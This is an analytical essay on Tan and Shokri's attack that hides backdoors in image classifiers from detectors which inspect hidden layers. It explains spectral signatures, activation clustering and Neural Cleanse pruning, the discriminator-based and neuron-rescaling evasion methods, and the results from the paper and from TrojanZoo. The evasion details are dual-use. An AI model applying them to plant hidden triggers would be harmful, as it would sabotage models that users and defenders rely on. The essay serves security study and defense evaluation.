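# Adversarially regularized backdoors and the detectors they evade: Tan and Shokri (2020)

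## Backdoors and the detectors that look for them in hidden layers

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that changes the model's output when a chosen pattern appears in the input and otherwise leaves its behaviour normal. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, showed that an attacker who controls training can hide such a rule from defenses that inspect a network's hidden layers. They added a term to the training objective that makes inputs with and without the pattern produce nearly the same activity in those layers. Three published defenses that rely on differences in this activity mostly stopped working as a result. The paper appeared at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2020.

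Tan and Shokri use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. In their set-up, the attacker adds a white square of 4×4 pixels to the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images and changes the label of each to a single class, such as "bird". A network trained on this data still recognises ordinary photographs, but it classifies a truck, frog or ship as "bird" if the image has the white square in the corner. The square is the trigger and "bird" is the target class.

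Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced backdoor attacks in *BadNets*. In one demonstration, a classifier of US street signs mistook stop signs with a particular sticker for speed limit signs. A backdoor attacker has to tamper with the model or its training data beforehand, but can then use the same sticker on any stop sign. In the better-known adversarial example, the attacker computes a small distortion for one image and doesn't change the model.

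An attacker wants a backdoored model to score high on two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target class. *SoK*, a review by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, found that those papers report attack success rate more often than any other measure. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues backdoored a traffic-sign classifier, using a white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. The attack succeeded on 97.40% of triggered images. Clean accuracy was 96.51%, against 96.83% for a model without the backdoor. A user who tests the model on ordinary images would not find so small a difference suspicious.

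### Who controls the training

A data-poisoning attacker can alter some training examples but does not train the model. For example, the attacker might upload a doctored dataset to a public repository. When a victim downloads the dataset and trains a model on it, the model learns the backdoor.

A training-control attacker trains the model, or controls its loss function (the quantity that training minimizes), and then supplies the trained model. Gu and colleagues considered such an attacker in a scenario where a user without enough computing power sends a network's architecture to an outside trainer. The trainer returns the weights, and the user accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set reaches a target. Within those constraints, the trainer may do anything, including adding mislabelled images, changing the learning rate or setting the weights by hand. They noted that earlier research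 on poisoning had typically let the attacker alter only a share of the data. That was a sensible assumption for models that took so little computation to train that nobody would outsource the job.

Researchers still divide attacks this way. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) lists the poisoned public dataset and the outsourced training job as separate realistic scenarios. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) sorts earlier attacks into data poisoning and supply-chain attacks, and counts adding a malicious term to the training loss as a supply-chain attack. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also treats control of the training data, the model and the source code as separate capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) studies only poisoning attacks,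 and does not count Tan and Shokri's attack as one because the attacker needs control of the loss function.

An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to defeat it. An attacker with either type of control can be adaptive.

### Same label, different reason

Each hidden layer of an image classifier turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations of its neurons, and the final layer turns the last of these lists into a class. The vector of activations that an image produces in a hidden layer is its latent representation. Defenders usually use the layer just before the output, where the features are most abstract.

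The backdoored network labels both an image of a sparrow and an image of a truck with a white square in the corner as "bird". The sparrow's representation contains bird features, while the truck's contains truck features plus whatever the network uses to register the square, so Tan and Shokri expect the two vectors to differ considerably. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) bases its detector on the same idea that the network gives both images the same label for different reasons, and that this difference should be evident in the activations.

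Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that training amplifies the gap because the trigger alone strongly indicates the label, so a network benefits from boosting that signal through its layers. Qi and colleagues give two explanations for why the gap should be large enough to detect, and call both heuristic. The first is that the trigger's signal has to overwhelm every feature in the picture that indicates "truck", and only poisoned images carry a signal that strong. The second is that the network has in effect learned two unrelated tasks, recognising objects and spotting squares, and there is no particular reason for the images from one task to resemble the images from the other.

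The separation between poisoned and clean images arises in the network rather than in the pixels. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of a set of handwritten digits and tried to find the poisoned images by clustering. They sorted 58.6% of the images correctly using raw pixels and 99.97% using the network's activations. Tran and colleagues also tried their method directly on the input images and found the signal too weak to use.

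Such detectors rely on what Qi and colleagues named the latent separability assumption, that poisoned and clean samples in the target class form separate clusters in latent space, while the samples of any other class form a single cluster. They found that the assumption held across a diverse set of published poisoning attacks. But the ordinary training loss does not enforce this regularity, because it rewards correct labels and has no term for where representations lie relative to one another. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor defense must assume something about the data or the attack, since the task is otherwise ill-defined, and names latent separability as an assumption that an adaptive attacker can violate.

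### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues published one of the first countermeasures to backdoors. It filters the training set, and it works as follows.

1. Train a network on the suspect data, poison and all.
2. Take one label. Run every training image with that label through the network and record its latent representation R(xᵢ).
3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, R̂, from each, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
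4. Compute v, the top right singular vector of M. This is the direction along which the centred representations vary most.
5. Score each image by its squared projection on that direction, τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5ε of them, where ε is the defender's upper bound on the amount of poison.
7. Repeat for every label, then retrain from a fresh random initialisation on what is left.

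The defender has to supply ε, the bound on the number of poisoned images. Because the defender does not know which class the attacker has targeted, the procedure discards images from every label. With a bound of 250, it discards 375 images per label to leave a margin for error. If there is a single target class, all the images it discards from the other labels are clean.

The method rests on a result from robust statistics. Let D be the distribution of clean representations under one label and W the distribution of poisoned ones, with means μ_D and μ_W. Let ε now stand for the fraction of poison in the mixture, below one half, and let σ² be a bound on the variance of each distribution in any direction. Then the condition is

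||μ_D − μ_W||² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

If the squared distance between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one is at least six times the variance within the groups (σ²) divided by the share of poison (ε), there is a cut-off for the size of the projection on v such that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean points lie above it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned points lie below it. This condition requires a larger distance between the two means when poison is rarer, about 11σ at 5% poison and about 24σ at 1%.

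In the proof, mixing the two groups adds a term ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ to the covariance, where Δ = μ_D − μ_W. This term is extra variance along the line that joins the two means. If Δ is long enough, the extra variance pulls the top direction v towards that line, and a projection on v then separates the groups. The condition is sufficient and nobody tuned the constant 6, so the filter may well succeed when the means are closer than this. But the guarantee depends entirely on the distance between the means relative to the spread around them, and training the network determines both.

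When Tran and colleagues added airplanes with a trigger to the "bird" class of CIFAR-10, the top singular value rose as expected, from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. They reported that 250 poisoned images, 5% of the 5,000 in one class, were enough for a working backdoor, with an attack success rate above 90%, though the rate varied with the trigger and the pair of classes. Some runs at 5% exceeded 99%, but one aimed at "bird" reached 74.2% and one aimed at "cat" 83.3%, and they note that their two illustrative examples needed 10%.

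Filtering worked well in nearly all of these runs and often removed every poisoned image. In the weak "bird" run it missed 57 of the 250, but the attack success rate after retraining was only 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues also take a network trained on the untrusted data and record its last hidden layer's activations for every training image. They group the images by the class the network assigns them and look for two clusters within each group.

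Distances become uninformative when vectors have many dimensions, so the defender first compresses the activations with independent component analysis, which re-expresses data as a small number of statistically independent signals. Ten components were enough, and using six or fourteen gave roughly equal results. The defender then runs k-means clustering with k = 2, which divides the points into two groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its own group.

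K-means always returns two clusters, whether or not the data is poisoned, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is bad. The most reliable test that Chen and colleagues found is exclusionary reclassification. The defender trains a new model on the data without one cluster, then uses it to classify the images in that cluster. In the results, l is the number of images assigned to their training label, and p is the number assigned to the most common other class. If the images are legitimate birds, the new model should classify most of them as birds, which makes l/p large. If they are trucks with a square that were labeled as birds, it should classify them as trucks, because it has never learned to associate the square with birds, and l/p should be near zero. By default, the defender treats a cluster as poisoned if l/p is below 1. In the experiments, poisoned clusters scored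 between 0 and 0.13 and clean ones 3.5 or more, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. However, the test works only if k-means separates the poisoned images cleanly. If many of them stay in the training data, the new model learns the backdoor too and classifies the excluded trucks as birds.

Comparing the sizes of the clusters is faster than retraining but less reliable. Clean classes tended to divide about evenly, while a class with 15% poison divided 15 to 85. But some clean digit classes divided 30 to 70, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison divided 29 to 71, so a defender could not have told them apart by size alone.

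### Neural Cleanse and the pruning of neurons

Wang and colleagues (2019) aimed to repair an already trained model. Their defender has the model and some correctly labelled clean images, and does not need the poisoned training data.

The defender first reconstructs a trigger for each class. An optimiser searches for a pattern Δ (a different quantity from the Δ above) and a mask m, which determines how far the pattern overwrites each pixel, such that stamping the pattern on clean images makes the model assign them to that class. The search minimises the classification error plus a penalty λ|m| on the size of the mask, so it favours small patches. Turning every truck, frog and ship into a "deer" normally takes a large change to the image, but if the model has a backdoor to "bird", changing a few pixels in the corner is enough to turn them all into "birds". A class whose reconstructed trigger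 is abnormally small is therefore suspect, and that trigger approximates the attacker's.

The repair prunes neurons in the hidden layer before the output, which means fixing their activations at zero. The defender runs the network on clean images and on images with the reconstructed trigger, and records each neuron n's mean activation over each set, z̄_cⁿ for the clean images and z̄_bⁿ for the triggered ones. The defender then prunes neurons in order of the gap |z̄_cⁿ − z̄_bⁿ|, largest first, until the reconstructed trigger no longer has any effect. This relies on an assumption similar to latent separability, that the neurons that implement the backdoor are the ones whose average activity changes most.

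In the traffic-sign model, the 1% of neurons most relevant to the backdoor had a mean activation of 43 on clean images and 304 on images with the real trigger. These neurons were enough to activate the backdoor, but others carried the same signal, so Wang and colleagues had to prune about 30% of the layer before the attack success rate fell to nearly zero. This pruning lowered clean accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Pruning could fail even against attackers who didn't try to evade it. In a face-recognition model with a trigger built around specific internal neurons, pruning 30% of the layer cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

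### What the defenders assumed about the attacker

Tran and colleagues assume an adversary who has access to the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, but the user trains the classifier. Chen and colleagues assume an adversary who can manipulate a fraction of the samples and their labels, but not the training process or the final model. Both filters therefore defend against an attacker who poisons the data. By contrast, Neural Cleanse's threat model explicitly includes a user who has outsourced training to a malicious third party, and Tan and Shokri's attacker is in that third party's position.

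Chen and colleagues considered whether an attacker could evade their filter. Their adversary has no control over the architecture, the hyperparameters or the regularizers (extra terms in the training objective), and so would have to craft poisoned images whose activations resemble those of the target class whatever the user chose for these. They saw no obvious way to do this within that threat model, but said the question needed more work. Tran and colleagues wrote that an undetectable attack would require "ruling out the existence of spectral signatures" or an argument that backpropagation, the procedure that computes how to adjust a network's weights, never produces them. An attacker who runs the training has a more direct option, which is to change the training objective.

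## How the attack trains a network to hide its backdoor

Training an ordinary backdoored network minimises a single quantity, the classification loss L(f(x), y). Here x is an image, f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs, and y is the label the attacker wants: "bird" for every image with the white square, and the true class for the rest. The loss is small when f(x) gives y a high probability. Because this loss has no term for the hidden layers, Tan and Shokri add one:

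L(f(x), y) + L_rep(z(x)).

The vector z(x) is the latent representation of x, and L_rep is a penalty that grows as the activations on triggered images diverge from those on clean ones. The notation is loose, because the penalty depends on the difference between two groups of images rather than on any one x. It covers two versions of the penalty, one that targets a single defense and one that should work against any defense that compares latent representations.

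### Shrinking the neurons that pruning would remove

The targeted version is aimed at the pruning step of Neural Cleanse, which removes neurons in order of the gap between their mean activation on clean images and on triggered ones. The attacker first trains a network with an ordinary backdoor and runs the pruning defense on it. The neurons that the defense removes form a set N_b, and the attacker assumes that most of them carry the backdoor. The attacker then retrains the network with the objective

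L(f(x), y) + λ·L_rep(z(x), z_target(x)),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and L_rep is the mean squared difference between the network's current activations and a set of target activations. For a neuron outside N_b, the target is its activation in the original backdoored network. For a neuron in N_b, it is that activation multiplied by k, a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose a backdoor neuron has a mean activation of 2 on clean images and 12 on triggered ones, a gap of 10. A neuron that helps to recognise trucks averages 5 and 4, a gap of 1. Pruning removes the backdoor neuron first because its gap is larger. Scaling the backdoor neuron's activations by k = 0.01 changes its averages to 0.02 and 0.12. Since |k·a − k·b| = k|a − b|, its gap falls to 0.1, while the truck neuron's gap is still 1, so pruning now removes the truck neuron first. By the time pruning reaches the backdoor neuron,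 it has damaged the model's ability to classify clean images.

The backdoor survives because the next layer computes weighted sums of these activations. If the weight on the shrunken neuron grows by a factor of 100, the neuron contributes exactly what it did before. The classification loss pushes the weights to compensate, since otherwise the network would stop classifying triggered images as "bird".

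In effect, the attacker has rescaled some neurons' activations. A neuron whose activations all shrink by a factor of 100 also has a standard deviation 100 times smaller, so a defender who divided each gap by the neuron's own standard deviation would recover the original order. This conclusion rests on algebra alone. The attacker's method also needs pruning to have worked on the original network, or N_b will contain the wrong neurons. Tan and Shokri warn that the method might not transfer well to other defenses.

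### Training against a discriminator

Let p_c be the distribution of latent representations of clean inputs and p_b the distribution for triggered inputs. In the general version of the attack, the attacker tries to make these distributions alike instead of defeating one statistic. To do this, Tan and Shokri train a second network to measure how far apart the distributions are, and call the method adversarial embedding.

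They split the model in two. The layers up to the latent representation form a feature extractor H, so that z(x) = H(x). The remaining layers form a classifier C, which turns the latent vector into class probabilities, so that f(x) = C(H(x)). The second network is the discriminator D. It takes H(x), without the image, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x carried the trigger. The correct answer is B(x), which is 1 for a triggered input and 0 for a clean one. The discriminator's loss L_D is the cross-entropy, which is −ln D(H(x)) for a triggered input and −ln(1 − D(H(x))) for a clean one, averaged over the inputs. Each network has its own objective to minimise:

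- the model, made up of H and C: L(f(x), y) − λ·L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))
- the discriminator D: L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

Because of the minus sign, the model's objective falls when the loss of the discriminator, D, rises. The attacker gives the user only H and C, which together have the same architecture as a network without a backdoor.

Suppose that in one round of the contest, H converts a batch of images, a few of them with the white square, into latent vectors, and one neuron is highly active whenever the square is present. The update to D puts more weight on that neuron, and D's estimates for the triggered images move towards 1. The model is updated next. Backpropagation through D shows that L_D would rise if this neuron were less active on triggered images or more active on clean ones, so the λ term adjusts H in that direction. The classification loss still requires the truck with a square to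 be classified as "bird", so H has to pass C some features that lead to this answer. The features that help D least are those that real birds produce too. In the next round the old cue is weaker, and the update to D shifts weight to whatever difference remains. C's weights don't affect L_D, so only the classification loss trains them.

The discriminator's loss has a natural reference point. If 5% of the inputs carry the trigger and D has learned nothing about how they differ, its best policy is to output 0.05 every time. Its cross-entropy is then

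−0.05·ln 0.05 − 0.95·ln 0.95 ≈ 0.150 + 0.049 = 0.199 nats,

a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A perfect discriminator would have a loss of zero. The model can push L_D above 0.199 for a while by making D's current rule wrong, but D can always go back to a constant 0.05, so a well-trained discriminator's loss will not stay higher than that. Accuracy would be a poor gauge here, because a discriminator that calls every input clean is right 95% of the time.

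The constant λ sets how heavily the model's objective weights the discriminator's loss relative to the classification loss. At λ = 0, the objective reduces to ordinary backdoor training. At λ = 10, raising the discriminator's loss by 0.01 nats improves the objective as much as cutting the classification loss by 0.1. If λ were very large, the model could do well on the objective by mapping every image to the same vector, which would leave D unable to distinguish backdoored images from clean ones but would also make C useless.

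In *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) had pointed out the same degenerate solution for a very similar objective, which they used to protect privacy. They trained their classifier against an adversary that estimated, from the classifier's output, whether a given record had been in the training data. Shokri co-wrote both papers, and the later one uses the technique for an attack rather than a defense.

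### The likeness to generative adversarial networks

The idea of training one network against another comes from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. They proved that once the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image. The 0.05 above corresponds to that 1/2 when one group makes up a twentieth of the inputs instead of half.

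Unlike a generative adversarial network, where the real images are fixed and only the generated ones change, the backdoor attack has H produce both distributions, so training can move either towards the other. H must also produce features the classifier can use. The attack is closer to the method of *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), which helps a classifier trained on labelled images from one source to work on unlabelled images from another. That method also has a feature extractor, a label predictor and a discriminator, and its objective is the label loss minus λ times the discriminator's loss. If the discriminator predicts whether an image carried the trigger instead of which source it came from, this objective is almost exactly the attacker's.

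This training doesn't guarantee that the distributions will match in practice. The convergence proof by Goodfellow and colleagues assumes networks with enough capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. With a small discriminator and a finite training run, the attacker learns only that this discriminator found little difference, and a defender's statistic might still detect a difference it missed.

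### Can the two distributions become equal?

Tan and Shokri expect p_c and p_b to become approximately equal during training. If p_c covers clean inputs of all classes, as the formulas suggest, this goal conflicts with a working backdoor. The argument that follows is an inference from their formulas and does not appear in their paper.

C receives only the latent vector, so if p_c and p_b were equal, it would label the same share of clean and triggered inputs as "bird". CIFAR-10's ten classes are equal in size, so an accurate model labels about 10% of clean images "bird". It would then label only about 10% of triggered images "bird", and the attack would fail. If C instead labelled every triggered image "bird", it would also label every clean image "bird", and clean accuracy would drop to 10%.

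Total variation distance makes this precise. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Consider the set of latent vectors that C labels "bird". Under p_b its probability is the attack success rate, s, and under p_c it is about 0.1. Therefore

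TV(p_c, p_b) ≥ s − 0.1.

An attack success rate of 95% implies a distance of at least 0.85, which is nowhere near equality.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved a related result in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. When the label proportions differ between two groups of inputs, a network that represents the groups identically must make errors, and they derived a lower bound on the sum of its error rates on the two groups. Their theorem covers two-class problems and does not address backdoors, but its structure also applies to them if the label is "bird or not".

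By the same reasoning, if the backdoor works every time and the model classifies clean images well, the model cannot keep a good discriminator's loss as high as 0.199 nats. The discriminator can, in principle, infer the predicted class from the latent vector. Any vector outside the "bird" region must come from a clean image. Inside the region, triggered images make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%. A discriminator that outputs 0 outside the region and 0.34 inside it has a loss of about 0.093 nats.

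It can still approach 0.093, which is enough to threaten the two dataset filters. D can learn about the trigger from the predicted class and from whatever else the vector reveals. The classification loss largely fixes the first part, since triggered trucks must be classified as "bird" and clean trucks must not. The λ term can reduce only the second, which is the difference between triggered trucks and ordinary birds. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both rely on this difference because they examine one class at a time. The two groups can overlap completely, since C should give both the same answer anyway. If they did, the two means in the spectral-signature condition would coincide and the extra variance between them would vanish.

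If the defender prunes using clean images from every class, neurons that signal "bird" will still be more active on triggered images than on the average clean image, however well the attack works. But the network also uses these neurons to recognize ordinary birds, so removing them lowers accuracy on clean images.

Tan and Shokri do not specify whether D sees inputs from all classes or only the target class. They define B(x) as 1 for triggered inputs and 0 otherwise, which most naturally suggests that D sees all classes. In their benchmark *TrojanZoo*, which includes the attack, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also describe a discriminator that separates triggered from clean inputs, and they do not mention restricting it to the target class. If D saw only the target class, exact equality would be a coherent goal, and the reference point would change. Triggered images made up 31% of the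 images with the target label in the CIFAR-10 runs, so a discriminator that could not tell them from clean images would output 0.31, with a loss of about 0.62 nats.

Later attacks differ in which clean inputs they compare with triggered ones. The objective of Doan and colleagues' 2021 attack, as described in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025), compares the latent vectors of all clean inputs with those of all triggered inputs. Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, compare triggered inputs only with clean inputs of the target class, reasoning that a well-trained backdoored model assigns almost all triggered inputs to that class. They replace the discriminator with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that the attacker can compute directly from two samples.

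Xia and colleagues also object that Tan and Shokri constrain only the last hidden layer. When they applied their own penalty to that layer alone, large differences remained in earlier layers. This would be expected, because the square is still in the image and some earlier layer has to detect it before H can give a truck the features of a bird.

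## What the experiments found and what a later benchmark added

Tan and Shokri tested the attack in four settings, combining each of two datasets with each of two network designs. The datasets were CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and GTSRB, with 51,839 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes of unequal size. They resized the GTSRB photographs to 32×32 pixels to match CIFAR-10. The networks were VGG-19, a plain stack of 19 layers with weights, and a 100-layer DenseNet, in which a layer also receives the outputs of several earlier layers.

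In each setting, Tan and Shokri first trained a network with an ordinary backdoor by putting the white square on 5% of the training images. This baseline shows how well a defense works when nobody is trying to evade it. They then trained the same network further against the discriminator, which had hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons. They chose λ, the weight on the discriminator's loss, separately for each setting, using values from 10 to 50.

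### The two dataset filters

To test a filter, Tan and Shokri applied it to the poisoned training set, retrained a network on the remaining images, and measured the attack's success rate on the new network. In the table below, the number before each arrow is for the ordinary backdoor and the number after it is for adversarial embedding.

| Setting | Spectral signatures: attack success after retraining | Activation clustering: adjusted Rand index | Activation clustering: attack success after retraining |
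| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% → 97.3% | 0.979 → 0.182 | 1.7% → 76.4% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.0% → 89.9% | 0.997 → 0.271 | 0.0% → 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% → 97.3% | 0.998 → 0.0006 | 1.9% → 96.2% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.3% → 90.3% | 0.997 → 0.642 | 1.1% → 74.3% |

Both filters nearly eliminated the ordinary backdoor, but neither eliminated the hidden one in any setting. Tan and Shokri also report how many poisoned images the spectral filter left behind, so the filter can be compared with random removal. The comparison below is calculated from their table and does not appear in their paper.

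In the CIFAR-10 runs, 2,241 poisoned images carried the target label, 31% of all the images with that label. Tan and Shokri gave the filter this percentage as its bound ε, which is more than a real defender would know. The filter removes 1.5ε, so it discarded 46.5% of the images with that label, or about 3,370. Random removal would have left about 1,200 of the poisoned images, or 53.5%. The filter left 1,406 with DenseNet, slightly worse than chance, and 1,050 with VGG, slightly better. Against the ordinary backdoor, it left 37 with DenseNet and 54 with VGG.

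The GTSRB results are stranger, because the filter removed mostly clean images. The 1,844 poisoned images made up 46% of the target label, so the filter discarded 69% of the label. Random removal would have left 31% of the poisoned images, but 68.5% remained with DenseNet and 54.4% with VGG. The label held about 4,000 images in total, of which the filter kept about 1,240. With DenseNet, 1,263 poisoned images remained, so practically every image the filter kept was poisoned, allowing for rounding in the 46%.

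This is a bad outcome for the defender, but it shows that the representations were still distinguishable. If the two groups had been thoroughly mixed, the filter would have kept them in their original proportions. In the DenseNet run, the spectral score still carried a lot of information about which images were poisoned, but the poisoned images had low scores instead of high ones. Training may have squeezed them into a tight group near the average while the clean images stayed spread out. A defender who discarded the lowest-scoring 31% would have caught about two-thirds of the poisoned images while losing almost no clean ones. However, the remaining 580 or so poisoned images might still have been enough for a backdoor, and the defender would have needed a reason to check the low scores.

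The DenseNet's retraining data would also have included hardly any genuine examples of the target sign, so the retrained network would probably have misclassified that sign in ordinary use, which its owner might notice. Tan and Shokri do not report clean accuracy for the retrained networks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Attack success after retraining is a coarse measure of how well the poisoned images were hidden, because a small number of them is enough to create a backdoor. Tran and colleagues usually needed only 250, and the spectral filter left more than 1,000 in each of the four settings with adversarial embedding. The filter would have had to remove nearly all the poisoned images to defeat the backdoor, so a filter somewhat better than chance would have scored about as badly as a useless one.

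### Reading the Rand index

The adjusted Rand index is more informative here because it measures the separation itself. It compares the true division of the images into poisoned and clean with the two clusters that k-means returns. The two divisions agree on a pair of images if both place the pair in the same group or both place the pair in different groups. The plain Rand index is the share of all possible pairs on which they agree.

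The plain index flatters bad clusterings. With 31% poison, a "clustering" that puts every image in one group agrees with the truth on 0.31² + 0.69² ≈ 57% of pairs. The adjusted version subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales:

adjusted index = (index − expected index) / (1 − expected index).

A perfect clustering scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average.

When two groups are the same size and k-means sorts a share a of each correctly, the adjusted index is (2a − 1)². The GTSRB groups were close to equal, at 46% and 54%, so the formula gives a rough idea of what the scores mean. An index of 0.271 corresponds to about 76% of images sorted correctly, and 0.642 to about 90%. In the VGG run on GTSRB, activation clustering found most of the poisoned images. If the errors fell evenly across the two groups, it missed around 180 of them. The retrained network's attack success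 rate was 74.3%.

Only the VGG run on CIFAR-10 reached an index near zero. Tan and Shokri list 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training for that setting and 30 for each of the others. Their plots of latent representations, where the poisoned and clean points overlap almost completely, also come from that setting and so show the attack at its best. In the other three settings, the two groups moved closer together but did not merge.

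The test favoured the defender in one respect, because Tan and Shokri skipped the step of deciding whether either cluster was poisoned and always removed the one with the larger fraction of poison. In practice, a defender facing two mixed clusters could easily remove the wrong one or neither.

### Pruning

The evidence on pruning is thinner because the targeted attack, which shrinks the neurons that pruning would remove, has results in only two of the four settings. Before testing it, Tan and Shokri ran the pruning defense on ordinary backdoors in all four. The defense failed on DenseNet with CIFAR-10 and VGG with GTSRB, where accuracy dropped below 40% before the backdoor disappeared. They reasonably left both out of the comparison, since an attacker has no need to evade a defense that doesn't work. But these failures mean that pruning was already unreliable against ordinary backdoors.

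For DenseNet on GTSRB, pruning reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate to zero and lowered accuracy by about 8 points. After the targeted attack, which scaled the backdoor neurons down by a factor of 100,000, pruning removed useful neurons first. Accuracy fell sharply, and attack success rose because the backdoor's signal grew relative to what was left in the layer.

Tan and Shokri show the general attack against pruning in one setting, VGG on CIFAR-10. The defender could still remove the backdoor completely, but only by pruning until accuracy fell to 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. They note that this network resisted pruning less well than the ones with the targeted attack. It also needed 1,000 epochs, whereas 30 were enough to get past the filters.

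In all of these tests, the defender pruned with the attacker's real trigger, because Tan and Shokri assumed that Neural Cleanse had reconstructed it perfectly. This assumption helps the pruning step, but the tests skip the first half of Neural Cleanse, the search that determines whether a model has a backdoor and which class it targets. Their results therefore don't show that adversarial embedding hides a backdoor from that search.

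The experiments have other limits. Every image was 32×32 pixels, and every backdoor used the same white square and the same target label. The results tables give one number per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. The extra term competes with the classification loss and so could reduce accuracy on clean images, but no table reports clean accuracy after adversarial embedding.

### The TrojanZoo benchmark

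Pang and colleagues reimplemented the attack for TrojanZoo, where they call it ABE, and ran it against a range of defenses that Tan and Shokri had not tried. They trained ten models for each attack and averaged the results. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results for ABE with those for a plain *BadNets*-style backdoor.

| Measurement | Plain backdoor | ABE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, no defense | 93.3% | 95.3% |
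| Clean accuracy | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| Neural Cleanse, anomaly index | 3.08 | 2.67 |
| TABOR, anomaly index | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| ABS, anomaly index | 3.02 | 8.45 |
| DeepInspect, anomaly index | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| NeuronInspect, anomaly index | 1.28 | 0.41 |
| STRIP, triggered inputs caught | 7% | 7% |
| NEO, triggered inputs caught | 29% | 28% |
| Neuron separation | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The first two rows give results that Tan and Shokri's tables don't include. A clean model scored 95.4%, so ABE lowered accuracy by less than half a point. ABE did less well on larger images. With an opaque 3×3 trigger on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 224×224 pixels, it succeeded on 82.6% of triggered inputs, compared with 90.0% for the plain backdoor. On a set of face photographs, the figures were 72.7% and 85.6%.

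Defenses that inspect a finished model use the anomaly index. Each defense gives every class a score, such as the size of the smallest patch that makes the model assign other images to that class. The index is the distance between the target class's score and the median, divided by the typical deviation. Pang and colleagues treat anything above 2 as a probable backdoor. Neural Cleanse, TABOR (a refinement of it) and ABS, which looks for neurons that strongly raise the model's output for a single class, all gave ABE an index above 2. DeepInspect and NeuronInspect did not, but they stayed below 2 for every attack in the benchmark, including the plain backdoor, so their failure to flag ABE is not evidence that its hiding worked.

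It makes sense that Neural Cleanse still worked. Adversarial embedding doesn't disable the small patch that Neural Cleanse searches for, because the attacker needs that patch to trigger the backdoor. Xia and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse also recovered triggers from models trained with their own hiding method, which penalizes differences in several layers. It did so less reliably on a dataset of faces than on CIFAR-10.

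The fine-pruning result is the most damaging to Tan and Shokri's account. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, then briefly trains the model on clean data. It cut ABE's attack success by 84.5 points, to about 11%, without reducing clean accuracy. A model without a backdoor would score close to that, 10%, by chance. Tan and Shokri had tested pruning with no further training, and they concluded only that the defender would need significant retraining to restore the original accuracy. The two results are compatible, since a defender who can fine-tune on clean data is in a much better position than one who only prunes.

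STRIP and NEO examine inputs while the model is in use. STRIP blends an incoming image with clean ones and flags it if the prediction hardly changes, on the theory that a trigger would dominate any mixture. It caught 7% of triggered inputs at a setting that also flagged 5% of clean ones, so it was almost useless. It caught the same share with the plain backdoor, so adversarial embedding doesn't explain this failure either.

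#### Why neuron separation measures something else

At first sight, the neuron separation scores in the last row of the table suggest that the hiding barely worked. To compute them, Pang and colleagues find the most active neurons in the layer before the output for clean inputs and for triggered ones, then measure how little the two sets overlap. The score runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no neurons in common. ABE's 0.54 means that about 63 of the top 100 neurons were the same, against 58 for the plain backdoor. In a model with no backdoor, where the square makes almost no difference, the score was 0.03.

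This measure, however, compares a truck with the same truck plus a white square, and any working backdoor has to keep the two apart. An attacker could defeat the two filters by making triggered trucks identical to real birds and still get a high neuron separation. This is because real birds and real trucks activate different neurons. A low score would be a bad sign for the attacker, and Pang and colleagues observe that more effective attacks tend to have higher scores.

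Tan and Shokri's measure would settle the matter, but TrojanZoo doesn't provide it. Although the benchmark's library includes spectral signatures and activation clustering, Pang and colleagues report no results for either in the main text or the appendix. They focus on users who receive a finished model and so can't clean its training data.

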